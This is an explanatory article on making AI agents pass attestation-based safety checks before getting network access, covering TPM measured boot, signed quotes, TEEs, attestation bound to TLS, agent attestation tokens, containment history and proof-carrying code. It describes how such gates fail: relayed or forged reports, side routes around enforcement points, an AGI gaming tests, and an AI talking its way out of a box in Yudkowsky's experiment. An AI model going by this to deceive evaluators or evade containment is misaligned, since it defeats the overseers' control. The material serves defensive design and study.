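# Requiring AI systems to pass a safety check before they connect to a network, and how such checks fail

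## What does it mean to make an AI system's network access conditional on safety?

A network gate is a rule, together with the equipment that enforces it, that lets a computer system connect to a network only after it passes a check. Companies have long used such gates for ordinary computers. For instance, a laptop with out-of-date antivirus software can reach only the servers that hold the updates until it has installed them. Some researchers and protocol authors now propose gates for AI systems, and some of them want the gate to check whether the system meets a safety specification, a written statement of what it must or must not do. The proposals range from admission rules for office networks to purpose-built processors for AI models that could threaten human survival.

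The simplest case is an office network. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out tasks for someone. *Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee's device that runs several agents at once, including a personal assistant, a coding agent and an agent that searches company documents. The company has approved some of these agents, and the employee has downloaded others.

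Suppose the coding agent starts up and needs the network. At first it can reach only the servers that take part in the check, which issue credentials, collect reports about the machine and fix any problems. The agent proves that it holds a secret key unique to this running copy of the program, and it may add evidence about the software and hardware it runs on. An admission function compares this evidence with the company's policy. If the agent passes, the function instructs a switch, router or gateway to open routes to the destinations the policy allows for this agent, perhaps the code repository and one outside model provider. If the agent fails, it still can't reach the general network. Admission expires after a set time, and the company can withdraw it sooner. A restarted or copied agent has to go through the check again unless it can prove continuity with the old one.

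Shang and colleagues argue for putting the check in the network rather than having each service demand its own password. They say that a service can turn an agent away only after the agent has reached it, and that many older services have no way to identify agents at all.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It carries no IETF endorsement. Its admission function establishes which agent is connecting and, optionally, the condition of the environment it runs in. This is not yet a safety check, because someone would still have to add a requirement to the policy that the agent behave well and find a way to test it.

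### The parts of a gate

The usual names for the parties come from an IETF consensus document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The attester is the machine that produces a signed report, called an attestation, on its own hardware and the software it is running. The verifier judges the report, and the relying party acts on that judgement. One organisation may fill several of these roles. In the office example, the company is both verifier and relying party. The next section explains how a machine can produce a report that a stranger should believe.

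The gate has two other parts. The enforcement point is the device or program that opens or blocks the connection, here the switch or gateway. The safety specification is the standard the verifier applies. Birkholz and colleagues deliberately leave that standard open. Their architecture establishes that a machine is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". For a bank's server, "good" might mean current software and an unmodified operating system, but for an AI system, most of the difficulty is in deciding what "good" means.

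A machine that fails the check can get reduced access or a referral for repair instead of a complete refusal, or its owner can take it out of service. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Even if a verifier is right about a machine, the relying party can choose badly, for example by giving a well-maintained agent access to payroll records it doesn't need.

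### Hashes, signatures, certificates and what they rest on

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always yields the same hash, changing a single bit yields a different one, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice make another file with the same hash. Engineers call the hash a measurement when they use it to recognise a piece of software or a configuration. An AI model is largely a file of numbers, its parameters, so a hash can identify a model exactly, but it doesn't show what the model will do. If a laboratory has tested a model and recorded its hash, a matching hash at the check before connection shows that this is the same model, but any assurance that the model is safe depends on how good the tests were.

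A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a secret key. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true, and a thief who has copied the secret key can produce valid signatures too.

A certificate is a statement, signed by some authority, that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or machine, sometimes with further facts attached. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in isolation and controls its access to the hardware, for AI models dangerous enough to threaten humanity. An AI regulator would sign a certificate for each of these hypervisors, with a field identifying it as a Guillotine hypervisor. A computer at the other end of a connection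 could then identify the traffic as coming from a potentially dangerous model and handle it with caution. The hypervisors would also block connections with one another, so that the models they run could not work together on improving themselves.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the gate to be secure. In Guillotine it includes the hypervisor software, the special chips underneath and physical safeguards, such as a mechanism that disconnects the network cables. Mickens and colleagues trust the human administrators only partly, and require them to vote on important decisions. The trusted computing base also includes the detector that decides whether the model is misbehaving, which they treat as a black box and only sketch. The design therefore assumes that the hardest problem, detecting misbehaviour, has been solved. That is a fair division of labour for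 engineers who specialise in isolation, but any claim that such a system is secure depends on this assumption.

### Four claims

For admission through a gate to be good evidence that a system is safe to connect, four claims must all hold:

1. The specification is adequate: a system that meets it is safe enough to connect.
2. The system meets the specification.
3. The report is true: the machine at the gate is running the system that somebody checked, unaltered.
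4. No other route exists: the system cannot reach the network except through the gate.

The coding agent shows how each can fail while the other three hold. The company's specification might require an approved version of the agent on a patched operating system. An agent could meet both requirements and still send confidential code to a stranger who worded a request cleverly, because the specification doesn't cover such requests.

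If the company adds a line forbidding such disclosures, adequacy improves but conformity becomes much harder to establish. A verifier can simply read a version number, but needs testing or proof to establish whether an agent will keep a secret under pressure. Testing can also mislead when the system is capable enough. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in *The AGI Containment Problem* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks) will probably want to pass a test if it knows it is being tested, even when it lacks the property the testers are looking for.

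The report can be false in a way specific to agents, because several of them may share one laptop and one network address. Shang and colleagues regard falsely associating an authenticated agent with another program's traffic as the primary security failure. A gate may require both proof of the agent's identity and evidence that its environment is sound. Neither establishes the other, so the gate has to tie both to the same key and the same connection.

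Shang and colleagues require a network layout that gives agents no path around the enforcement point, whether through a second network interface or an unprotected gateway. People as well as programs open such paths. Babcock and colleagues note that developers may create unintended connections to get around a technical problem.

Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose, for illustration, that we are 80% confident that the specification is adequate, 99% that the system meets it, 99% that the report is true and 95% that no other route to the network exists. The chance that all four hold is at most 80%, the smallest of these figures, and at least 73%, which is 100% minus the sum of the four chances of failure. Both limits apply however the failures depend on one another. Cutting the chance of a false report tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the lower limit only to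 73.9% and leaves the upper limit at 80%.

### Running, connecting and acting

A safety check can control whether a model runs at all, whether a running system connects to a network, or whether it takes a particular action. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use case for each, but they intended only one of them for controlling admission to a network.

Checks that a device must pass before it can run a model began as a way to protect trade secrets. A manufacturer wants to put a machine-learning model into devices without letting customers inspect it, so a server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device whose protected environment has passed a check. The same mechanism can be used for safety. In Guillotine, a control terminal confirms that a machine has genuine chips and a valid hypervisor before loading a model onto it. Such a check works only if it controls access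 to the model, because anyone who already has a copy of the parameters and suitable hardware can run the model without passing it.

A safety check at the point of connection, as in the office case, covers every kind of traffic, including traffic to services that make no provision for AI agents. The check is coarse, because an admitted agent can still send a harmful message to a permitted destination. Shang and colleagues therefore insist that admission must not give an agent unrestricted authority inside the network.

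As an example of checking single actions, Birkholz and colleagues describe a power grid or chemical plant whose equipment accepts commands only from requesters that satisfy a policy. Another Internet-Draft, *Agent Identity Protocol*, applies a similar idea to agents. Each agent uses a registered key to sign every action it sends out. A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, verifies the signature, consults a policy and then allows, denies or holds the action. The proxy can check what the agent is trying to do, which a network switch mostly cannot, but only for actions that pass through the proxy.

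The three gates also differ in when they check the system. A gate on running may check only once, when the system loads. A gate on connecting checks at admission and at each renewal, and a gate on actions checks every action. The longer the interval between checks, the more the system can change.

### From the sealed box to the networked agent

Unlike permanent isolation, a safety gate lets an AI system connect to a network once it passes a check. Much of the older debate about confining AI conflated the two.

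In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler to restrict superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being locked in a house with masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, and argued that over years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also objected to building rules into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

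Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of his AI-box experiment opens with one speaker proposing to seal an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers, so that it could not get out "until we were convinced it was safe". A second speaker replies that a superhuman AI would talk its way out, because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky then played the AI in two text conversations of at least two hours each, in March and July 2002, with volunteers who had the power to release it. He agreed to pay $10 in the first and $20 in the second if the volunteer refused. Babcock and colleagues report that he persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out and that others replicated the result. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal. They are most relevant to safety checks in which a person judges the system by talking with it. A system cannot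 talk its way past a comparison of two hashes, but people still write the specification, grade the tests and hold the administrators' passwords.

By the mid-2010s, researchers were treating containment as an engineering problem with a list of requirements. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed blocking internet access under their first requirement, as the most obvious measure. They explained that air-gapping, or physically disconnecting a system from the network, was not enough because the system could still tamper with its test records or the hardware it runs on. They also noted that the problem is circular, since the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) conceded to sceptics that containment was not a long-term solution. They proposed using it to develop and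 test systems until those systems had learned human values and would accept correction, and so no longer needed containment. This proposal in effect makes network access conditional on safety.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic, citing a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement successfully. It also reports a mathematical result by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The reasoning follows Alan Turing's. It uses a program that first runs another program to its end and then does harm. Deciding whether the first program does harm requires knowing whether the second ever ends, and Turing showed that no general method can determine that. The result is sound, but a gate does not need to classify every possible program. It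 can refuse any system its verifier cannot classify, although it will then turn away some that would have been harmless.

The advice to keep powerful AI offline reached a wide public at about the time the industry had clearly stopped following it. In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, presented what he called the conventional past wisdom as a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give it a public interface that lets outsiders build it into their own programs, and don't start an arms race. Industry, he wrote, had violated every one of these rules. A summary of his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *The case for halting AI development*, names two systems that people had already put online: Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and AutoGPT, a program that lets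 a language model pursue a goal by itself. Tegmark's rule against connecting, as worded, doesn't say when a system could be allowed online. The speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue sets the condition "until shown safe", and the containment researchers set a more careful version of it.

Agents with network access are now ordinary office software. According to Shang and colleagues, companies use them to retrieve internal documents, query databases, call outside models and start long chains of work without continuous supervision. In *Network Trust Framework for AI Agents*, a draft from the China Internet Network Information Center, Yu (2026) expects agents to communicate across organisations and clouds, and says that existing agent mechanisms often treat the network underneath as a neutral pipe. The older advice was to keep a system isolated unless there was a reason to connect it. On a typical company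 network today, agents can connect by default, because the network admits the laptop and any agent that someone later starts on it, approved or not, can use the laptop's access.

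## How can a network check a machine before admitting it?

Companies usually control which laptops join their networks with 802.1X, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that is much older than AI agents. It controls access at each network port. When someone plugs in a laptop, the switch blocks everything except login messages, which it passes to an authentication server. If the server accepts the laptop's credentials, the switch opens the port. Wireless access points can work the same way. The check establishes only who is connecting, so an infected laptop with valid credentials still gets in.

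During the 2000s, several vendors responded to worms, which spread between computers without anyone's help, by adding a check on the machine's condition. In Cisco's Network Admission Control, a small program on the laptop collected facts such as the version of its antivirus software and sent them to a router. The router relayed them to a central server, which decided how much access to give the laptop. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, presented Trusted Network Connect in 2005 as an open design that would let products from different vendors work together. Microsoft built Network Access Protection into Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008. Administrators wrote a health policy, which might require recent updates and a working firewall, and a policy server compared each computer's report with it.

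Cisco declared its product end-of-life in November 2011. Microsoft deprecated Network Access Protection in Windows Server 2012 R2, removed it from Windows Server 2016 and shipped Windows 10 without the client program. Other vendors' products still use the same approach.

A company that runs such a check must expect it to block some legitimate computers, because not every laptop will be up to date. Companies usually quarantine these computers on a separate virtual network that leads only to update servers. Another method is the captive portal, which intercepts web requests and shows a page of instructions instead. Quarantine suits faults that a download can fix. An AI agent with an outdated configuration could download the current one, but there may be no patch for a model that has failed a test of its behaviour.

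### The lying endpoint

These products shared a weakness: the network relied on a program on the laptop to report the laptop's condition truthfully. Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues (2008) acknowledged this in *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)*, which set out requirements for a common standard. They write that a machine "needs to be trusted to accurately represent" its posture, meaning its security-relevant configuration. Malicious software that controls the operating system can feed false answers to the program that collects the posture, so the network may admit a dangerous machine that has passed every test. The standard put "lying endpoints" out of scope and left them to other bodies, including the Trusted Computing Group.

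That choice was reasonable because Sangster and colleagues had in mind mainly companies that own both the network and the computers on it, and employees whose contracts let the company inspect them. A contractor who agrees to the company's rules could also take part. A coffee shop could not use the system on its customers' laptops, because the customers haven't agreed to an inspection and it might invade their privacy. Printers and other devices that can't run the reporting program need a separate local rule.

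Such a check is good at catching neglect, but a safety gate for AI systems may also have to catch false reports. An operator who wants to put an unapproved model online has a reason to falsify the report, and an AI system that has gained control of its machine could falsify it too. For these cases, the gate needs a report that neither the software being checked nor the machine's owner can forge.

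### Measured boot

In hardware attestation, a component beneath the software being checked reports on that software, rather than the software reporting on itself. On many computers, the hardware root of trust includes a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small protected chip or an equivalent part of a larger chip, which holds secret keys and a set of registers.

The process begins when the computer starts. Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine with three layers: start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader that chooses which operating system to start, and the kernel, or core, of that operating system. The start-up code computes the bootloader's hash and records it before running the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, which can then do the same for applications. Each layer must be recorded before it runs because an altered bootloader could misreport the kernel's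 hash, but it cannot erase its own hash, which the start-up code has already recorded.

The TPM's registers make the record hard to erase. Software can't write a chosen value into one of them. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM replaces the old value with a hash of that value joined to the new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious software can add measurements but can't remove any. The registers that record the start-up sequence reset only when the machine restarts, which repeats the measurements.

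As a toy example, suppose the hash function is replaced by a simple rule: multiply the old value by 31, add the measurement and keep the last three digits. The register starts at 0. The bootloader, the kernel, an AI agent's program and the agent's configuration file have the measurements 412, 87, 655 and 316, so the register goes to 412, then 859, then 284 and finally 120. If someone edits the configuration file, its measurement might become 918, and the register ends at 722. If the original configuration loads before the program, the register ends at 950. Anyone could work out which extra measurement would bring this toy register back to 120, but nobody can do so in practice with a sound hash function.

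The verifier can't tell from a single value which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection, because the verifier can apply the extension rule to each entry in turn and check that the result equals the register value the TPM has signed. If they match, the verifier can trust the log and examine each entry.

As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to send the TPM measurements of the computer, because the TPM doesn't inspect it directly. The first code to run is therefore also part of the root of trust. If that code records a false hash for the bootloader, nothing later in the chain can be trusted, so designers try to put the code where malicious software can't change it.

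### The signed quote

The verifier now needs to learn the register values without relying on the software that passes them along. The exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a secret attestation key. The result is a quote.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to a manufacturer it trusts.
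4. The verifier confirms that the nonce in the quote is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the register values with reference values, which record what approved software should produce.

The certificate chain matters because anyone can generate a key and sign a false report with it. In the certificate, the manufacturer states that the private key exists only inside one of its chips. The verifier stores the manufacturer's public key in advance and checks the chain against it. This makes the factory part of the trusted computing base. If the chip generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave the chip, but the manufacturer must still make sure it certifies the chip's public key and not an attacker's substitute. If the factory generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, it must also protect the copy, the equipment and any keys used to protect them.

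A valid chain shows that the chip is genuine, but a company wouldn't want to admit every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the company could register the keys of its own devices, or run its own authority that vouches only for them. They add that many attacks require physical possession of a machine, so a verifier may reasonably trust one in a locked room more than the same model in somebody else's hands.

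The nonce prevents a machine from reusing a quote it made last week, when it was in better condition. A signed timestamp can also establish freshness, but it needs a clock the verifier can trust, and many protected environments don't have one. Alternatively, a separate service can send out new identifiers at intervals, so that a report carrying the latest one must be recent. A nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the number. The measurements inside may date from the last restart, weeks earlier. The machine can also change just after signing, a time-of-check gap that a later section covers.

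Comparing a single file with its reference value is simple, but doing this for a whole computer is laborious. Each legitimate update produces a new hash, which someone must publish and the verifier must accept before machines begin installing the update. Otherwise, the first machines rejected are those that update most promptly. A policy can reduce this problem by accepting any value from a list, or any version number within a range.

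Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this exchange with an AI agent. Agents can keep signed records of their actions, but the software that signs them is the same software that might not be trustworthy, so Sokolov combined such a record with a quote. A simulated start-up filled four registers, one of which held a stand-in for the hash of the agent's model. When the registers held the expected values and the nonce was fresh, the verifier returned "Attested". When Sokolov changed the stand-in to simulate a swapped model, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched, and the verifier returned "Contested". It returned "Expired" when an old quote was sent in response to a new nonce.

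The quote also contained a hash of the action's recorded outcome, and the verifier rejected a forged outcome presented with the same quote. Sokolov notes that this ties an outcome to a machine's state, but that an outsider may not be able to reproduce the outcome because many models generate text partly at random.

This experiment demonstrated the procedure with a TPM emulator, a program that imitates the chip, so it had no hardware root of trust. The register held a made-up value instead of a real model's hash, and the small verifier program did not check a manufacturer's certificates. The result gives no reason to think the full version would be hard to build from existing parts, but testing its security would require a real chip.

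### Protected environments on processors and AI chips

With measured boot, the verifier must approve many layers of software, including the firmware, the operating system and the drivers. A flaw in any of these can undermine everything that runs above it, and on a rented machine the cloud company's administrators control most of those layers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much the verifier must approve. The processor sets aside memory for one program or one virtual machine, encrypts it and blocks the rest of the computer from reading or changing it. Intel's SGX can protect a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system.

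When a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, the processor or its security firmware records a hash of the initial contents. It can later issue a report containing that hash, signed with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip maker. The report also has a field for data the program supplies, such as a nonce or the hash of a public key. An outside party can use the report to check what started inside the TEE without approving the host's whole operating system, but must still trust the processor, its firmware and everything loaded into the protected memory.

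Large AI models do most of their computation on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that sit beside the main processor. A report on the main processor alone would not cover the accelerators. Some accelerators therefore have a confidential-computing mode and their own signing key. Nvidia's H100, for example, can issue a signed report on its firmware and settings. Software in the main processor's TEE can check that report and then exchange encrypted data with the accelerator.

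Birkholz and colleagues use the term "composite device" for a machine like a server with one main processor and eight accelerators. Their own example is a large router with many slots, each able to report on itself. One slot collects the others' reports, adds a description of how the parts fit together and sends everything to the verifier. A check of the server would similarly have to cover all nine parts, because an accelerator left out of the check could run unapproved software.

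Even a complete set of device reports may not identify the AI model. The start-up process routinely measures firmware and operating systems, but the model's parameter file usually loads later, as data. Someone has to write trusted software that hashes the file as it loads and adds the hash to the report. Sokolov observes that not all deployments do this today.

### Passports and background checks

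A network switch is poorly suited to evaluating all this evidence because Intel, AMD, Arm and other makers use different report formats, and the reference values change constantly. The RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues assigns that work to the verifier, so the relying party only has to interpret the verifier's signed conclusion. That conclusion can be a yes or no, or a longer description to which the relying party applies its own policy.

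The verifier's conclusion can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to many relying parties, as a traveller shows one passport at several borders. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer, as an employer might contact a candidate's former university.

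A machine outside the network can't obtain a passport unless it can reach the verifier, so it must either get one on an earlier visit or use a quarantine network that includes the verifier. In a background check, the switch or access point forwards the machine's evidence to the verifier, so the machine needs no route of its own. One device may use both models, such as a passport to join the network and a background check when it asks a server for confidential records.

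A passport is quick to check and still works when the verifier is offline, but it describes the machine as it was when the passport was issued. In 2008, Sangster and colleagues had already allowed a network to accept a similar document, a dated and signed statement that a laptop had recently passed, instead of running a full new check. A background check gives fresher evidence but delays each connection. It also lets the verifier see which machine is contacting which service, and when. If one company or government agency ran the verifier for many networks, it would accumulate a detailed record of who was using AI systems and where.

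The evidence is sensitive because a list of exact software versions shows an attacker which known flaws to try. A machine may therefore require proof of the verifier's own condition before sending anything. A relying party may require the same proof before it accepts the verifier's conclusions, and RATS allows the verifier to go through attestation to provide it. This sequence of checks must start with a key or a machine that somebody decides to trust without a further check.

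The relying party can be inside the machine itself instead of being a network switch. One use that Birkholz and colleagues describe is a watchdog, a timer in a protected part of a computer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh evidence of the machine's health. It is meant to counter malicious software that blocks updates by preventing a restart, and it works without the network's help.

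### Tying the report to the connection

A truthful, fresh report can still describe the wrong machine. An infected laptop with valid login credentials could connect to the gate, pass the nonce it receives to a clean laptop, and submit the clean laptop's valid quote as its own. Sangster and colleagues described this problem in 2008 and recommended cryptographically linking the posture report to the login session, so that the network could verify that both came from the same machine.

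The attestation report must also be tied to the encrypted connection that follows. Most internet traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on fresh secret keys and at least the server usually proves its identity with a certificate. The certificate contains no information about the server's condition, so a hacked server can present a valid one. Attestation can provide that information, but only if the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

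One way to ensure this is to include a value unique to the connection in the signed report, beside the nonce. The value could be a hash of a key used in the handshake, or a number that both sides compute from their shared secrets. The relying party computes the value for its own connection and compares it with the one in the report. A report obtained from another machine would contain a different connection's value and fail the check. The protected part of the machine must fill in the value itself. If it signed any value an outsider supplied, an attacker could get another machine to sign a report that passes.

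The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group is preparing a standard for such checks. Its charter covers only TLS 1.3 and DTLS 1.3, the version for datagrams. The group may add extensions but not change the underlying protocol. Either side of a connection, or both, could present evidence of its condition. A client could do so anonymously, which would suit a network that needs to check a machine without knowing who owns it.

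*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft edited by Mihalcea (2026), lists the group's goals. The first is to bind evidence to the connection, which the draft calls paramount for every use. The evidence must also be fresh, and the system must work with both passports and background checks.

Another goal is for attestation to add to ordinary proof of identity, not replace it as some earlier designs did. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed two protocols in which the server sent attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate. An attacker could then divert a client to a different server. A hospital's computer, for example, might send patient records to a machine that passes attestation but belongs to a criminal. Mihalcea therefore also wants the evidence tied to the identifier that the infrastructure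 provider gave the machine.

The draft calls for a secure way to discover whether the other side supports attestation, with a "graceful fallback" if it doesn't. That is sensible for a general internet protocol, where most machines won't support attestation for years. In a safety check before admission, the fallback would have to be quarantine or refusal. Otherwise a machine could avoid the check by claiming not to support attestation.

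Some goals for these checks conflict. Mihalcea wants relying parties to be able to request new evidence during a long connection. For example, an AI agent must report its current permissions before it makes a payment. The draft's other goals include little added delay and no loss of privacy compared with an ordinary connection. More frequent and detailed reports improve security, but they take time and make a machine easier to track.

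The working group hasn't yet settled how to meet these goals. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) proposes extensions that carry the evidence during the handshake, and includes a network access point among their uses. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) compares that approach with attestation before or after the handshake. Formal analysis in *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) suggests that evidence exchanged only during the handshake may not bind strongly enough to the data that follows, a weakness covered in a later section with other attacks on attestation. By late September 2026, the IETF listed the goals draft, revised on 15 September, as a working-group document, while the competing protocols were still proposals from individuals.

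### What an AI agent's report might contain

The checks described so far would work for any program. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a standard set of facts for an AI agent to report. It builds on the Entity Attestation Token, a general IETF format for signed statements about a device. That format has no fields specific to AI. In the paper's first use case, an agent presents its model's hash and its data retention policy before it can use a protected service.

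A verifier can confirm some of the proposed fields more fully than others. A hash is computed from a file, but several other fields contain statements that somebody typed in.

| Field | What it contains | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the model's parameters and architecture, as stored in a file | A measurement by the layer beneath the agent |
| Input policy digest | Hash of the rules on which inputs the agent may use | A measurement of the rules, which doesn't show that the agent follows them |
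| Training data identifier | Name of the dataset | The developer's word |
| Privacy parameter | How strongly training limited the influence of any one person's data | The developer's word |
| Data retention policy | For example "none", "session" or "24h" | The operator's word |
| Permitted interfaces | Addresses of the services the agent may call | The operator's word, unless other equipment enforces the list |
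| Software bill of materials | A list of the software the agent depends on, or a link to one | Whoever compiled the list |

The token's signature covers every field, so it would be equally valid whether the account of the training data was true or false. A verifier could ask for more evidence, such as an auditor's signed statement that a model with this hash was trained on that dataset, but the check would then depend mostly on the audit.

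Several organisations are often responsible for an agent, so the profile nests one token inside another. The hardware attests to the protected environment, which sits below the agent and measures it. The agent's software then checks each model provider's signature before loading a model. A lead verifier can send each part of the report to a specialist, such as one that keeps a catalogue of approved models. If one part fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole report unless its policy expressly allows partial trust.

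Many agents send requests to a main model on a provider's servers, so the laptop has no model file to hash. Messous and colleagues suggest that these agents report a model identifier, which the verifier can match to a statement from the provider. This is much weaker than a measurement, because the provider could change the model behind the identifier. A stronger version would require the provider's servers to attest to the agent. The profile also recommends hashing the stored model file rather than the copy in working memory, which is practical but misses any change made after loading.

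The profile's 23 February 2026 version is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and its stated expiry date was 27 August 2026. An earlier Internet-Draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, which has also expired, proposed that agents report their functional and reasoning capabilities. Messous and colleagues present their profile as more measurable, but it still includes a free-text field for capabilities, whose contents a verifier cannot directly confirm.

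### An altered agent at the gate

In the office example, the company has approved a configuration file for its coding agent. The file lets the agent reach the code repository and one outside model provider, and requires it to ask before running a command. With the toy numbers from above, the file's measurement is 316, and the verifier checks that the register ends at 120. Someone then edits the file to add an unknown file-sharing site and remove the requirement to ask.

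When the laptop starts the next morning, the bootloader, kernel and agent program are unchanged, so the register reaches 284 as usual. Before the agent starts, the operating system measures the configuration, gets 918 and extends the register to 722. The agent requests access and the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs 722, the nonce and a value for the current connection. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer and the nonce is correct, but the register value is 722 instead of the expected 120. The verifier reads the log, finds that the fourth entry is wrong and reports the failure. The switch leaves the agent in quarantine, where it can fetch the approved file. After a restart, the register ends at 120 and the agent gets its usual access.

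The person who edited the file might try to hide the change. If they alter the log to show 316, the verifier calculates 120, which does not match the signed 722. If they send yesterday's quote, it has the wrong nonce, and if they send one from a colleague's untouched laptop, it has the value for a different connection.

This gate detected an unapproved file, but it can't determine whether the change was dangerous. It would also block the agent if someone had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. It can miss important changes too. If the approved configuration makes the agent download its instructions from a web page each morning, the hash stays the same whatever the page contains. The company would have to measure the downloaded instructions as well, or refuse to approve agents that load them that way.

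## Could an AI system be required to prove its safety first?

A gate that compares hashes checks only whether software is the approved version. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, proposes checking what the software can do. Secure hardware would allow a program to run or a machine to act only after verifying a mathematical proof that the program or machine meets a safety specification.

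The basic component is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In formal verification, engineers state a specification in a logical language and prove that every possible run of a program meets it, in steps small enough for a machine to check. Proof-carrying code comes with such a proof. The receiving machine checks the proof against the program and its own copy of the specification, and runs the program only if every step is valid, so the machine's operator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program.

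As a toy example, suppose a gateway has five approved destinations, numbered 0 to 4. A language model picks a whole number, and the gateway divides it by five and connects to the destination whose number equals the remainder. The specification requires that the gateway connect only to approved destinations. Testers could try a million numbers and still leave most untried, but a one-line proof covers them all, because dividing a whole number by five always leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all of these are approved. The proof holds even if the model is hostile, and nobody has to understand the model. But it doesn't cover what the model sends to those five destinations.

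Tegmark and Omohundro would run proof-carrying code on provably compliant hardware, which is hardware proven to meet a specification. One of their examples is a graphics processor that can run only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a rule before it allows an action, such as making a DNA sequence or flying a drone. A provable meta-contract controls how people create or change other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design program, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the plan could fail at any stage.

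These checks control whether software can run or act, but they could also control whether it can connect. For example, a network switch governed by a provable contract could open a port only to software that carries a proof about where its traffic can go. Tegmark and Omohundro want all sufficiently powerful hardware to be required to refuse software that lacks the necessary proof. They compare this to drug approval, but with automatic enforcement.

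### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. If the language has 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 possible strings of 100 symbols, far too many to try. But checking one candidate only requires reading it from start to finish. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

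The search is easier if it can be divided into parts. Finding two separate proofs that each take 2^20 attempts requires about 2 million attempts in total, while finding both as a single string could take 2^40, or about a trillion. Human programmers already divide their work this way, because they usually have an informal reason why each part of a program is correct.

An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker. People need to understand the specification and the checker, but they don't need to read the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann similarly argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Checking wouldn't have to delay every start-up, because an operating system could use hashes to recognise programs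 that have already passed.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy" to verify easily. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then turn those algorithms into ordinary code. Either the network would write the code, or another AI would extract the algorithm from the network's internals. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add. The tool wrote a Python version of the network's algorithm, and the researchers proved that this version adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

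Unlike addition, most of the work people give to language models has no exact specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that converting a network's knowledge into code may require an AI at least as capable as an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. Today's office agents are built on neural networks and could not pass a gate that required a full proof of their behaviour. A gate could still require a proof about each action they recommend, or require them to run inside verified software like the toy gateway.

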